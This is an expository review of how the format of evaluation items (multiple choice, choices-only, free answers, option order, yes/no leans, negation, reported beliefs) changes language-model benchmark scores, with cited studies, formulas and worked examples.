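A model may answer an item correctly in one format and fail it in another. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice items as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three phrasings of each. They counted an item as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three phrasings right. The nine-billion-parameter model GLM4-9B solved only 12.1% of the test items in all four formats. Human checkers found that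 91.7% of a sample of rewrites kept the intended answer, so faulty rewrites explain some of the failures. Training on other items in all four formats raised the share solved in all four to 19.6%, while extra training on multiple-choice items barely changed it. Some of the failures therefore probably came from unfamiliar formats rather than missing facts.

### Answering without seeing the question

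Choices-only accuracy is how often a model picks the right option when it sees the options but not the question. To measure it, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone. They used a benchmark's training items, or half of its test items if the benchmark had no training set, and then tested the model on items it hadn't seen.

The trained classifier scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, where guessing gives 10%. It scored higher on two benchmarks that people had already tried to repair. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, got a second version with two options per question after critics showed that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. The classifier scored 83% on this version. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, compared with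 87% on HellaSwag itself.

These results show that right and wrong options differ in ways that a classifier can learn. In MMLU-Pro, one likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the distractors, so they may differ in style from the original answers. The results don't show that a model taking the test uses these differences. The classifier learned from labelled items in the same benchmark, which a tested model should not have seen. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can see the question may also work out the answer without using the cues, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. Readers also can't correct a model's MMLU-Pro score by subtracting 41 points, because the model might know the answers to the items that can be answered from the options alone.

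Recent models can do well without seeing the question, even if nobody trains them to. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% of 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges correctly this way. Ovcharov then removed the items that Haiku could reliably answer without the question, which left 8,128. Still without the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on these, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Filtering a benchmark against one model evidently doesn't stop stronger models from answering without the question.

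A model can score above chance without reading the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the same items because it answered A on 92% of them, and A was correct on 29%. Ovcharov corrected for this by subtracting the score each model would have gotten from its letter preferences alone. That left 26.5 points for GPT-5.6, 24.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5 for Llama.

The exam questions had been public since July 2024, so the models may have memorised some of them. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor per item and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, but it was no more likely to answer those items correctly without seeing the question than other items. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of its success.

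The format of the options mattered more than the subject. On LEXam, another set of law exams, models scored at chance without seeing the question. Its options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing on their own.

### When a choices-only success reflects knowledge

One of the Ukrainian questions asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is "Perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "Perform various everyday transactions". The Civil Code uses the word "minor", so a model that picks the right option without seeing the question may be recognising the law, which is part of what the exam is meant to test.

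In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) examined models' written reasoning on multiple-choice items. They tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, both with the question shown and with only the answer options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Letting models reason first improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 model-benchmark pairs, fewer than when the models could see the question. Longer reasoning also helped only slightly, which is evidence against the idea that better reasoners are mainly better at exploiting the options.

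The researchers then classified the strategies in 180 ARC responses from three models. Some were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the messiest number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of correct answers but only 9% of wrong ones. Shallow strategies were more common when the model got the answer wrong.

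A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In one of three checks by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. The reasoning was therefore consistent with the choice, but the model could still have chosen first and explained afterwards. The researchers treat the reasoning as soft evidence, and they could not rule out that some benchmark questions had been in the training data.

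*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a later tool, builds on this distinction by having three models answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. It reports a shortcut only when they find the right answer but their guess doesn't match the real question. On the original TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of items with an apparent shortcut from 83% to 6%. But a model that had memorised an item could also reconstruct its question, so the 6% may leave out some correct answers that involved no reasoning.

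Whether inferring the question from the answer options is a flaw depends on what someone wants to claim. It takes knowledge and skill, so it is some evidence that a model knows the subject. It is poor evidence that the model can answer open questions, because they have no answer options.

The *BenchMarker* audit of 12 benchmarks found that badly written items affected model rankings more than shortcuts did. Removing the items with shortcuts left ten models in the same order. Removing items that broke two or more rules for writing exam questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth, a larger change than removing the same number of items at random. The model judges that looked for these errors agreed only moderately with human annotators, so individual verdicts are unreliable.

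Attempts to make items harder can introduce distractors that are actually correct. According to Balepur and colleagues, the share of items with such a distractor rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One MMLU-Pro item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The reference answer is "zero", but another option says "does not change". A model that knows the answer can lose the point by choosing the second option.

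### Letting the model answer freely

Answer matching removes the options, so they can no longer help or mislead the model. Chandak and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The evaluator selects items that make sense without options and have only one correct answer.
2. The tested model receives the question alone and writes an answer.
3. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the written answer and the reference answer. It decides whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question.
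4. The evaluator reports the share of answers that match.

For the item about atomic number, a matcher should accept both "zero" and "it does not change". Accepting both answers requires no knowledge of physics.

To compare ways of marking, the researchers used Scott's π, a measure of agreement between two graders. If $p_o$ is the share of responses on which they agree and $\bar p$ is the average share that they mark correct,

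$$\pi = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad p_e=\bar p^2+(1-\bar p)^2.$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If both graders mark half of the responses correct, $p_e$ is 0.5, so agreeing on 98.5% of responses gives a π of 0.97 and agreeing on 63% gives 0.26.

The first test used difficult MATH problems, for which rule-based software can check free-form answers against reference answers. The table shows how well other methods agreed with that software when used to evaluate Qwen2.5-7B.

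| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option with the highest likelihood | 0.07 |

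The low score for multiple choice, a π of 0.26, means that success at choosing was a poor guide to whether the model could produce the answer to the same problem. It doesn't mean that the multiple-choice marking was faulty, because the test made the model answer again under different conditions, while the matchers graded the same free answers as the software. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose correctly but failed to produce the right answer.

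Software can't check most answers written in ordinary language, so for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses per benchmark. They compared each response with the reference answer, often spending more than a minute on it and using web searches and calculators. The analysis kept only questions that both graders thought had a single answer and were specific enough to answer without the options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without the reference answer did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers.

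Answer matching also changed the rankings. GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while a version of Llama 70B trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Some of the changes were statistically significant, but the 126 questions used from GPQA-Diamond are too few to separate closely matched models. At 60% accuracy, roughly the best models' score on that benchmark, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points.

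The rankings shifted here, but they did not shift when the *BenchMarker* audit removed shortcut items. This may be because removing the options takes away every kind of help they give, including the chance to check an answer or infer what the question requires. The two studies also compared different models.

The method works only for some questions. Keeping only suitable questions cut the datasets by more than half and raised the share of science and mathematics questions, so the new score covers a narrower range of subjects. Questions with several distinct correct answers need several reference answers. Proofs, translations and summaries need other methods, because two good answers may have little in common.

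*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) reports that vague answers and responses that offered several answers did not fool the matchers, and that wordy responses often scored lower than ordinary ones. The choice of matcher was a bigger problem, as Gemma-2-2B-IT gave far higher scores on GPQA-Diamond than other matchers did. Chandak and colleagues found that generating and matching free-form answers together cost no more than multiple choice, since models tend to write longer responses when they have options to consider.

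### The order and letters of the options

If an evaluator keeps the multiple-choice options, their order can affect the model's answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* by putting the correct answer at A in every MMLU question, then at B, then C, then D. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst accuracy across the four positions. None of the models used an extended thinking mode.

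| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Larger models generally did better than the smallest one, but a larger model was not always less sensitive. Qwen3 235B was more sensitive than Qwen3 32B when it answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning helped most models, though GPT-5.2 had its worst result with reasoning and five examples. The effect was often larger in languages other than English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Li and colleagues used only 1,425 questions for each non-English language, so a gap of about two points could be noise, but a gap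 of 20 points could not.

Most benchmarks spread the correct answers over the letters, so a model's preference for one letter partly averages out. The preference can still change which questions the model gets right. Suppose a model answers ten four-option questions four times each, with the options rotated so that every option appears once at each letter. On eight questions, it always picks the same option, and it is right on six of them. On the other two, it always answers A, regardless of which option is there. Its accuracy is 80% when every correct answer is at A and 60% when they are all at B, C or D. The average is 65%, although the model reliably picks the right answer to only six questions.

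Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that such behaviour has two parts. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. If $f$ gives each letter's share of all answers and $g$ its share of the answers to the questions that flip, then

$$\operatorname{sd}(f) = \text{flip rate} \times \operatorname{sd}(g),$$

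where sd is the standard deviation across letters. A question whose chosen option never changes contributes one answer to every letter, so it can't make the shares uneven. In the example, A gets 40% of all answers and every other letter gets 20%, a standard deviation of 0.087. That equals the flip rate of 0.2 times a skew of 0.433.

Correcting for a model's preference for certain answer letters can reduce the variation in its accuracy without making model rankings more stable. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, taking the most probable letter as the answer. On the benchmarks with more than two options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on the letter of the correct answer, and 15.4% of model pairs swapped ranks. Dividing out each model's general letter preference cut the variation to 9.6 points, but just as many pairs swapped ranks. Combining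 the probabilities from each ordering of the options and its reverse cut the variation to 8.2 points and the share of pairs that swapped ranks to 10.6%.

The combined method made answers more stable but often settled on a wrong one. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer rose by 6.2 points. This makes sense if answers flip mainly when a model is unsure, because a correction can remove the effect of the option's letter but can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Ok and colleagues found that answers flipped more often when the top two options had similar probabilities, and that more accurate models had much lower flip rates. When Ovcharov withheld the question, leaving the model little to go on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time if the correct answer was at A and 65.0% if it was at D.

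### The position of the instruction

The layout of the rest of the prompt can matter even more. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters. In one comparison, they moved the task instruction and the list of possible labels to the start of the prompt, away from the request for an answer. They ran five models on 500 examples from each of five benchmarks.

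On AG News, where a model sorts news items into four topics, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell for the other four models on AG News, and for all five on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The ten drops ranged from 6.1 to 47.1 percentage points.

The change had little effect on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks with longer questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that when a short text is far from its instruction, a model may try to continue the text instead of classifying it, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the lost points come more from mistaking the task than from being unable to recognise a news topic.

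Moving the instruction may not have caused the whole drop. The baseline was the average of three other prompts, one of which included three solved examples, and the prompt with the moved instruction had none. The largest of the five models had 7.6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much the layout matters for today's leading models.

### When the scorer misses the answer

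In the same audit, the researchers found a scoring failure in their own software. On ARC-Challenge, the five models averaged 79.6% over four prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. A fifth prompt asked them to think step by step and give the letter on the last line, and the average fell to 14.2%, well below chance. The scorer accepted an answer only if the response or its last line began with the correct letter, so a model that ended with "The correct answer is B" got no credit even when B was correct.

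Karmakar and Chatterjee corrected the scoring in two ways without asking the models to reason again. First, they searched the responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is", which raised the average to 75.5% and recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy. Second, they added a request for the final answer to each response and made the model write a single letter. This raised the average to 80.8% and recovered 102.0% of the loss. Because the second method forces an answer, it can also count lucky guesses from responses that never reached a conclusion.

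The two repairs gave the most different scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, 71.0% with the first and 89.6% with the second. The model had often repeated itself until it hit the length limit, so the search rule had no clear answer to find. The first corrected score alone would make the model look worse at reasoning than it was.

Pattern-matching rules can also fail to find an answer in larger models' responses. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on GPQA, one such rule failed on 21.2% of responses from Apertus 70B, an open-weight model, but on only 4.9% of those from the eight-billion-parameter version and 3.6% of those from Gemma-3 27B. On ARC-Challenge, the same rule failed on only 0.1% of Apertus 70B's responses, so a scorer that works on one benchmark may not work on another.

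Better extraction can make these failures rare. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used a language model to find the chosen letter, with pattern matching as a backup. This method recovered a valid answer from 99.9% of about 102,000 responses by recent commercial models.

The evaluator also has to decide how to score the responses that remain unreadable. Leaving them out of the average can greatly inflate a score if there are many. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports a case in which the same responses scored 100.0% when only readable answers counted and 0.2% when all responses counted, because only about one response in 500 was readable, and it was right. AthenaBench's software leaves out unreadable answers when models rate the severity of security flaws, which affected nine of ten models. Counting those answers as the worst possible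 errors lowered scores by up to 85.4 points.

The right rule depends on the purpose. A company that needs a model to follow a strict output format may count unreadable answers as failures, while a researcher measuring what the model knows should try to recover them. Publishing the full responses lets others apply a different rule, which is how Karmakar and Chatterjee could correct their ARC-Challenge scores.

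## How the type of statement and a lean towards yes or no change the score

A true/false or yes/no item gives a model one claim to accept or reject, unlike a multiple-choice item. A single fact can supply several such claims.

| Form | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." | True |
| False statement | "Sydney is the capital of Australia." | False |
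| Negated statement | "Sydney is not the capital of Australia." | True |
| Reported belief | "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that?" | Yes |

A model that knows the capital of Australia has the facts it needs for all four items, and the last requires no knowledge of geography. Yet accuracy often differs between the items.

The gap in accuracy between true and false statements varies by model. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises tests of 24 models. Those released before GPT-4o averaged 84.8% on true claims and 71.5% on false ones, while newer models averaged 91.1% and 91.5%. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025), which used true/false versions of mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 and Llama-8B tended to do better when the correct answer was "False", but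 Gemma and Llama-1B did better when it was "True".

A model that scores higher on false sums than on true ones is more likely to have a response bias, a tendency to favour one answer whatever the content, than to know more about false sums. The preference for option A in multiple-choice tests is another example of this bias.

### Separating discriminability from a lean

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people judge faint or uncertain signals. For true/false items, the theory starts from two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of true statements that the model accepts as true, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of false statements that it accepts as true.

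The theory assumes that each statement gives the model some evidence that it is true. The amount varies between statements but is higher on average for true ones. The model answers "true" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, the response criterion. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for true and false statements, in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages.

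In the simplest version, the evidence follows a normal distribution for both kinds of statement, with the same spread. This is the equal-variance assumption. With $\Phi(x)$ as the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$,

$$H=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right),\qquad F=\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right).$$

Solving for the two unknowns gives the formulas that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models:

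$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. A positive $c$ means that the model is reluctant to answer "true", and a negative $c$ means that it does so readily.

Suppose model A accepts 75% of true statements and 25% of false ones, while model B accepts 95% and 45%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if 50% of statements are true | 75% | 75% |
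| Accuracy if 80% are true | 75% | 87% |
| Accuracy if 20% are true | 75% | 63% |
| d′ | 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.35 | 1.64 + 0.13 = 1.77 |
| $c$ | 0 | −0.76 |

On the balanced set, the two models score the same. B has the higher d′, so it is better at telling true from false, but it loses points by accepting too many statements as true. Without that lean, it would score about 81%. When 80% of the statements are true, B scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%, and its lean is close to the best for that mix. With the best criterion for its own d′, A would score about 84%, so most of B's 12-point lead comes from its lean rather than from knowledge.

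Real models can differ widely in how readily they say yes. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 yes/no questions about inferences involving words such as "probably" and "might". For example, "she must be at the party" implies that she is probably there, but "she might be at the party" doesn't. On questions without negation, Qwen3 8B accepted 92.5% of the valid inferences and 61.4% of the invalid ones, while Granite 3.2 8B accepted 40.6% and 9.1%. Both models would score about 66% on a balanced set, and they separate valid from invalid inferences about equally well, with d′ values of 1.15 and 1.10. But if 80% of the inferences were valid, Qwen3 8B would score 82% and Granite 51%.

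A model's criterion can also change while its discriminability stays about the same. Dong and colleagues studied questions about whether a situation calls for an action, such as using a humidifier in a dry room. They made models more likely to act by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, then trained each model to imitate its own altered copy. In four models, this shifted the criterion without significantly changing discriminability. Accuracy on other benchmarks rose for models that had acted too rarely and fell for those that had acted too often.

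Even a sentence in the prompt can have this effect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a human or an AI had written various German texts, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. The difference moved $c$ by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. Some shift is reasonable, since a judge who knows that most texts are by an AI should answer "AI" more readily. For an ideal judge, the log-odds of that answer would rise by ln 16, or about 2.77, from the 20% prompt to the 80% prompt. Models with only initial training shifted by 6–51% of this ideal amount, while five of the six models with further training as assistants shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount.

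### How far to trust d′

The conclusion that model B discriminates better than model A depends on assuming normal distributions. Suppose instead that each model recognizes half of the true statements as true and half of the false ones as false, and guesses on the rest. If A says "true" for half of its guesses, its hit rate is 50% + 25% = 75% and its false-alarm rate is 25%. If B says "true" for 90% of its guesses, its rates are 50% + 45% = 95% and 45%. These are the same rates as before, but under this assumption the two models know the same amount.

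Researchers can't tell which account is right from one pair of rates per model. They need to see how the hit rate changes with the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. The points fall on a straight line if the models either know the answer or guess, and on a curve if the account based on normal distributions is right.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted such curves to three small models. He used the probability that a model gave its own answer as the evidence, and tested how well this separated right answers from wrong ones. The equal-variance assumption failed in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, because the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. If true and false statements differ in the same way, a better measure is

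$$d_a=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\big[z(H)-s\,z(F)\big],$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the evidence for false statements divided by that for true ones. With $s$ = 0.6, which is typical of the two instruction-tuned models Cacioli tested, A would get 1.31 and B 2.09. This would widen B's lead, but judging a given statement is a different task from producing an answer, so the right value of $s$ for true/false tests could be quite different.

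When a model accepts nearly every true statement, the formulas also can't show whether it discriminates well or just leans towards "no". In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), hit rates were close to 100% throughout, so differences in both d′ and $c$ reflected only the false-alarm rate.

An evaluator can avoid relying on a criterion or assuming normal distributions by giving each statement a score and computing the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. But the AUROC depends on how the evaluator obtains the scores. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same set of true and false statements. In English, using the probability that a model answered "True" gave an AUROC of 0.62. Dividing that probability by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to 0.74. Comparing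 the probability the model gave the statement itself under a factual and a non-factual description gave 0.78.

### Do models lean towards "no"?

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit known as acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias, using 37,975 question variants based on legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of a question asked the model to choose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

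In English, the models leaned towards "no", whereas people tend to lean towards "yes". When Braun changed the neutral question to a yes/no question, the models answered "no" between 31% and 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent second label. GPT-4o, for example, chose the second label 1,265 times out of 3,394 but answered "no" 2,145 times. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

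Whether a lean towards "no" raised or lowered a model's accuracy depended on which errors the model was already making. Mistral Small had often wrongly answered "yes" on one task about confidentiality, so the lean raised its accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely made that mistake on a task about non-compete clauses, and the lean lowered its accuracy.

Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. Pairs of opposite questions offer a way to check this. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures the lean as

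$$\beta=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{question})+P(\text{yes}\mid\text{opposite question})-1.$$

A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so its $\beta$ is zero. In Braun's English data, Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 38% of the "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions, which gives a $\beta$ of +0.30. $\beta$ is about −0.02 for GPT-4o and at least +0.20 for the other three models, so four of the five models leaned towards "yes" for this pair of wordings.

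The models consistently rejected the claim more often than they had in the neutral version. They may have become more sceptical, or may have favoured the first label in the neutral question because it came first. Braun reached a different conclusion because he compared the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with how often the models had chosen the second label, but "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first label.

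Dong and colleagues also found that most models leaned against the action itself, not just towards the word "no". They tested 16 models with reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the action is a good idea. In four models, a preference for the word "no" explained nearly all of the apparent lean against acting. The other 12 leaned against acting whichever word expressed it.

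Two leans can add together or cancel each other out. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten leading commercial models on moral dilemmas, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. The dilemmas have no reference answers, so the results measure consistency rather than accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended thinking, had a lean of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, made up of a preference for the word "no" (−0.70) and a preference for the last option (−0.21). GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, looked almost unbiased at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it leaned +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Asking a question both ways round would therefore have missed a large bias in Luna.

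A model's lean can also depend on its set-up. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (2025), one set-up of Llama 3.1 8B labelled 78.33% of statements false, while another, hosted by Amazon, labelled 56.05% false. In fact, 53.95% of the statements were false.

### Reporting the worse of two accuracies

Hasan and colleagues recommend a simple check for yes/no benchmarks. They compute accuracy separately for items whose correct answer is "yes" and items whose correct answer is "no", and report the lower figure, which they call the floor:

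$$\text{Floor}=\min(\text{Acc}_{\text{yes}},\,\text{Acc}_{\text{no}}).$$

A high accuracy on one kind of item can hide a very low accuracy on the other. The floor is the lower of the two accuracies, so it is 0 for a model that always says "yes" and 0.5 for one that flips a coin. Qwen3 0.6B said "yes" to nearly everything, so its floor was 0.095, although its overall accuracy of 54.8% might suggest a little skill at logic. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5.

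The floor reveals a lean towards "yes" or "no", but the lean still affects it, so a floor below 0.5 doesn't show that a model is guessing. On questions without negation, Qwen3 4B accepted 46.7% of valid inferences and only 1.4% of invalid ones. Although its floor on these questions is 0.467, worse than a coin flip, its d′ is 2.11, higher than model B's. It separates valid from invalid inferences well but leans strongly towards "no".

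The low floors are also partly due to how Hasan and colleagues ran the test. They turned reasoning off where they could and read only the first word of each response. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave no clear "yes" or "no" 61.5% of the time, and they counted all of those responses as wrong. Negated questions also lowered the floors of some strong models. Claude Opus 4.7's floor was 0.570 overall but 0.870 on questions without negation.

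### Negated statements and questions

In these tests, models averaged 52.3% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid", but 33.6% when the same questions said "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. A model answering at random should score about 50%, so 17.5% suggests that it consistently interpreted the question another way. As Hasan and colleagues point out, "Is it not correct that...?" can be a request for agreement, in which case "yes" means "yes, it is correct" and is wrong according to the answer key. Much of this drop probably comes from a different reading of the English rather than a failure of logic.

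*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by having models complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It compared the scores that six open-weight models gave to two possible next words, such as "frog" and "mammal", with and without the "not". Accuracy was 92–97% without the negation and 45–58% with it.

Adding "not" still shifted the models' preference towards the correct word in 95–98% of cases. Suppose a model scores "frog" five points above "mammal" without the "not", and one point above with it. The preference has moved in the right direction, but the model still answers "frog". This measure of sensitivity is generous, because even a tiny shift counts.

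An intervention provides better evidence that the models can process negation. Zhou and colleagues stopped the later layers of each model from drawing on most of the earlier words in the sentence, and accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69%. They chose the best starting layer using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. Still, the result suggests that the later layers sometimes overrode a correct response to "not".

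Newer commercial models also struggle with negation, at least on unusual questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any other city would be correct, but the eight models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

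These errors are weak evidence about factual knowledge, since every model had just answered the ordinary question correctly. The open-weight models repeated that answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues explain this as a failure to suppress a strong response. The model might instead treat such an odd question as a typing mistake and answer the question the user seems to have meant. The team's experiments on the models' internal activity support the first explanation for several open-weight models, but did not include the commercial models.

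Laubrock's results suggest that language models can make wrong true/false judgments because they fail to use information they contain. He trained simple classifiers to detect from the models' internal activity whether negated geographical statements were true, and the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate for every model. Several models with only initial training did not use this information in their answers. Further training as assistants largely fixed the problem.

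### Reported beliefs

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known test of reported beliefs, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), in *Belief in the Machine*. They collected 500 true statements and changed details in each to make 500 false ones. They then put all 1,000 into 13 templates to make 13,000 questions. One template reads "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?", where *p* is the statement. The right answer is "yes" even if *p* is false.

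When a speaker stated a false belief, models often denied that the speaker held it. In the study's 2025 version, which covered 24 models, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true first-person beliefs to 64.4% on false ones. Nature Asia reports that newer models' accuracy fell by an average of only 1.6% on false beliefs when someone else held them, as in "Mary believes that *p*".

One objection is that the models are following a different conversational norm. Someone who says "I believe that we only use 10% of our brains" may want to know whether it is true, and a helpful listener might correct them. In Stanford University's interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, who led the study, says ChatGPT responds to this belief by explaining that it is a myth.

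The data support part of this objection. A model that didn't know whether *p* was true would have no basis for treating true and false beliefs differently, so the gap is a sign of factual knowledge. The good results on Mary's beliefs also suggest that newer models can separate a belief from a fact. But a model can correct a speaker and still acknowledge what they believe, and answering "no" to "Do I believe that *p*?" is wrong.

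Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested the objection more directly in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*. They gave ten open-weight models KaBLE statements with 18 ways of expressing a belief, then added instructions that required or forbade fact-checking. The table shows the models' accuracy on the false statements.

| The speaker's words | No instruction | Must fact-check | Must not fact-check |
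|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The models made far fewer errors when told not to fact-check, and more when told to do so. Without either instruction, they were also less accurate on "I seriously doubt" when the doubted statement was true (54.4%) than when it was false (69.1%). One would expect this reversal if the models were judging whether the speaker was right, since it is reasonable to doubt a false statement.

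However, the correct answer in this test was always "yes", so an instruction that made models say "yes" to everything would also have raised their scores. In signal detection terms, the test measures hits but not false alarms. In a separate experiment that included a check for this, Nguyen and Salim reduced the attention that Llama 3.1 8B paid to the false statement while it answered. The model then confirmed more false beliefs (71% instead of 59%) but was only slightly worse at recognising that the statements were false (80% instead of 83%). A general lean towards "yes" would have lowered the second figure more. The other nine models showed little or no improvement, or mixed results.

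So the objection probably explains much, but not all, of the gap. Even with fact-checking forbidden, models got about a fifth of the false beliefs in the first row wrong. Nguyen and Salim didn't test any closed commercial models, and the models in the 2025 study are now old, so it is unclear how large the gap is for today's leading systems. A low score on these items is a reason to doubt that a model keeps track of what a user believes, but not that it knows the facts.

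### Facts, opinions and social claims

The subject of a statement also affects accuracy, most obviously in tests of common sense. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with statements from an existing dataset of 4,407, and whether most other people would agree. The statements ranged from "Plants cannot survive without light" to "Eighty percent of success is showing up".

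Since many of the statements have no correct answer, the researchers compared the models with the human majority. A model's score combines how often it agrees with the majority and how often it correctly predicts what the majority thinks:

$$\text{score}=\sqrt{\text{agreement}\times\text{prediction}}.$$

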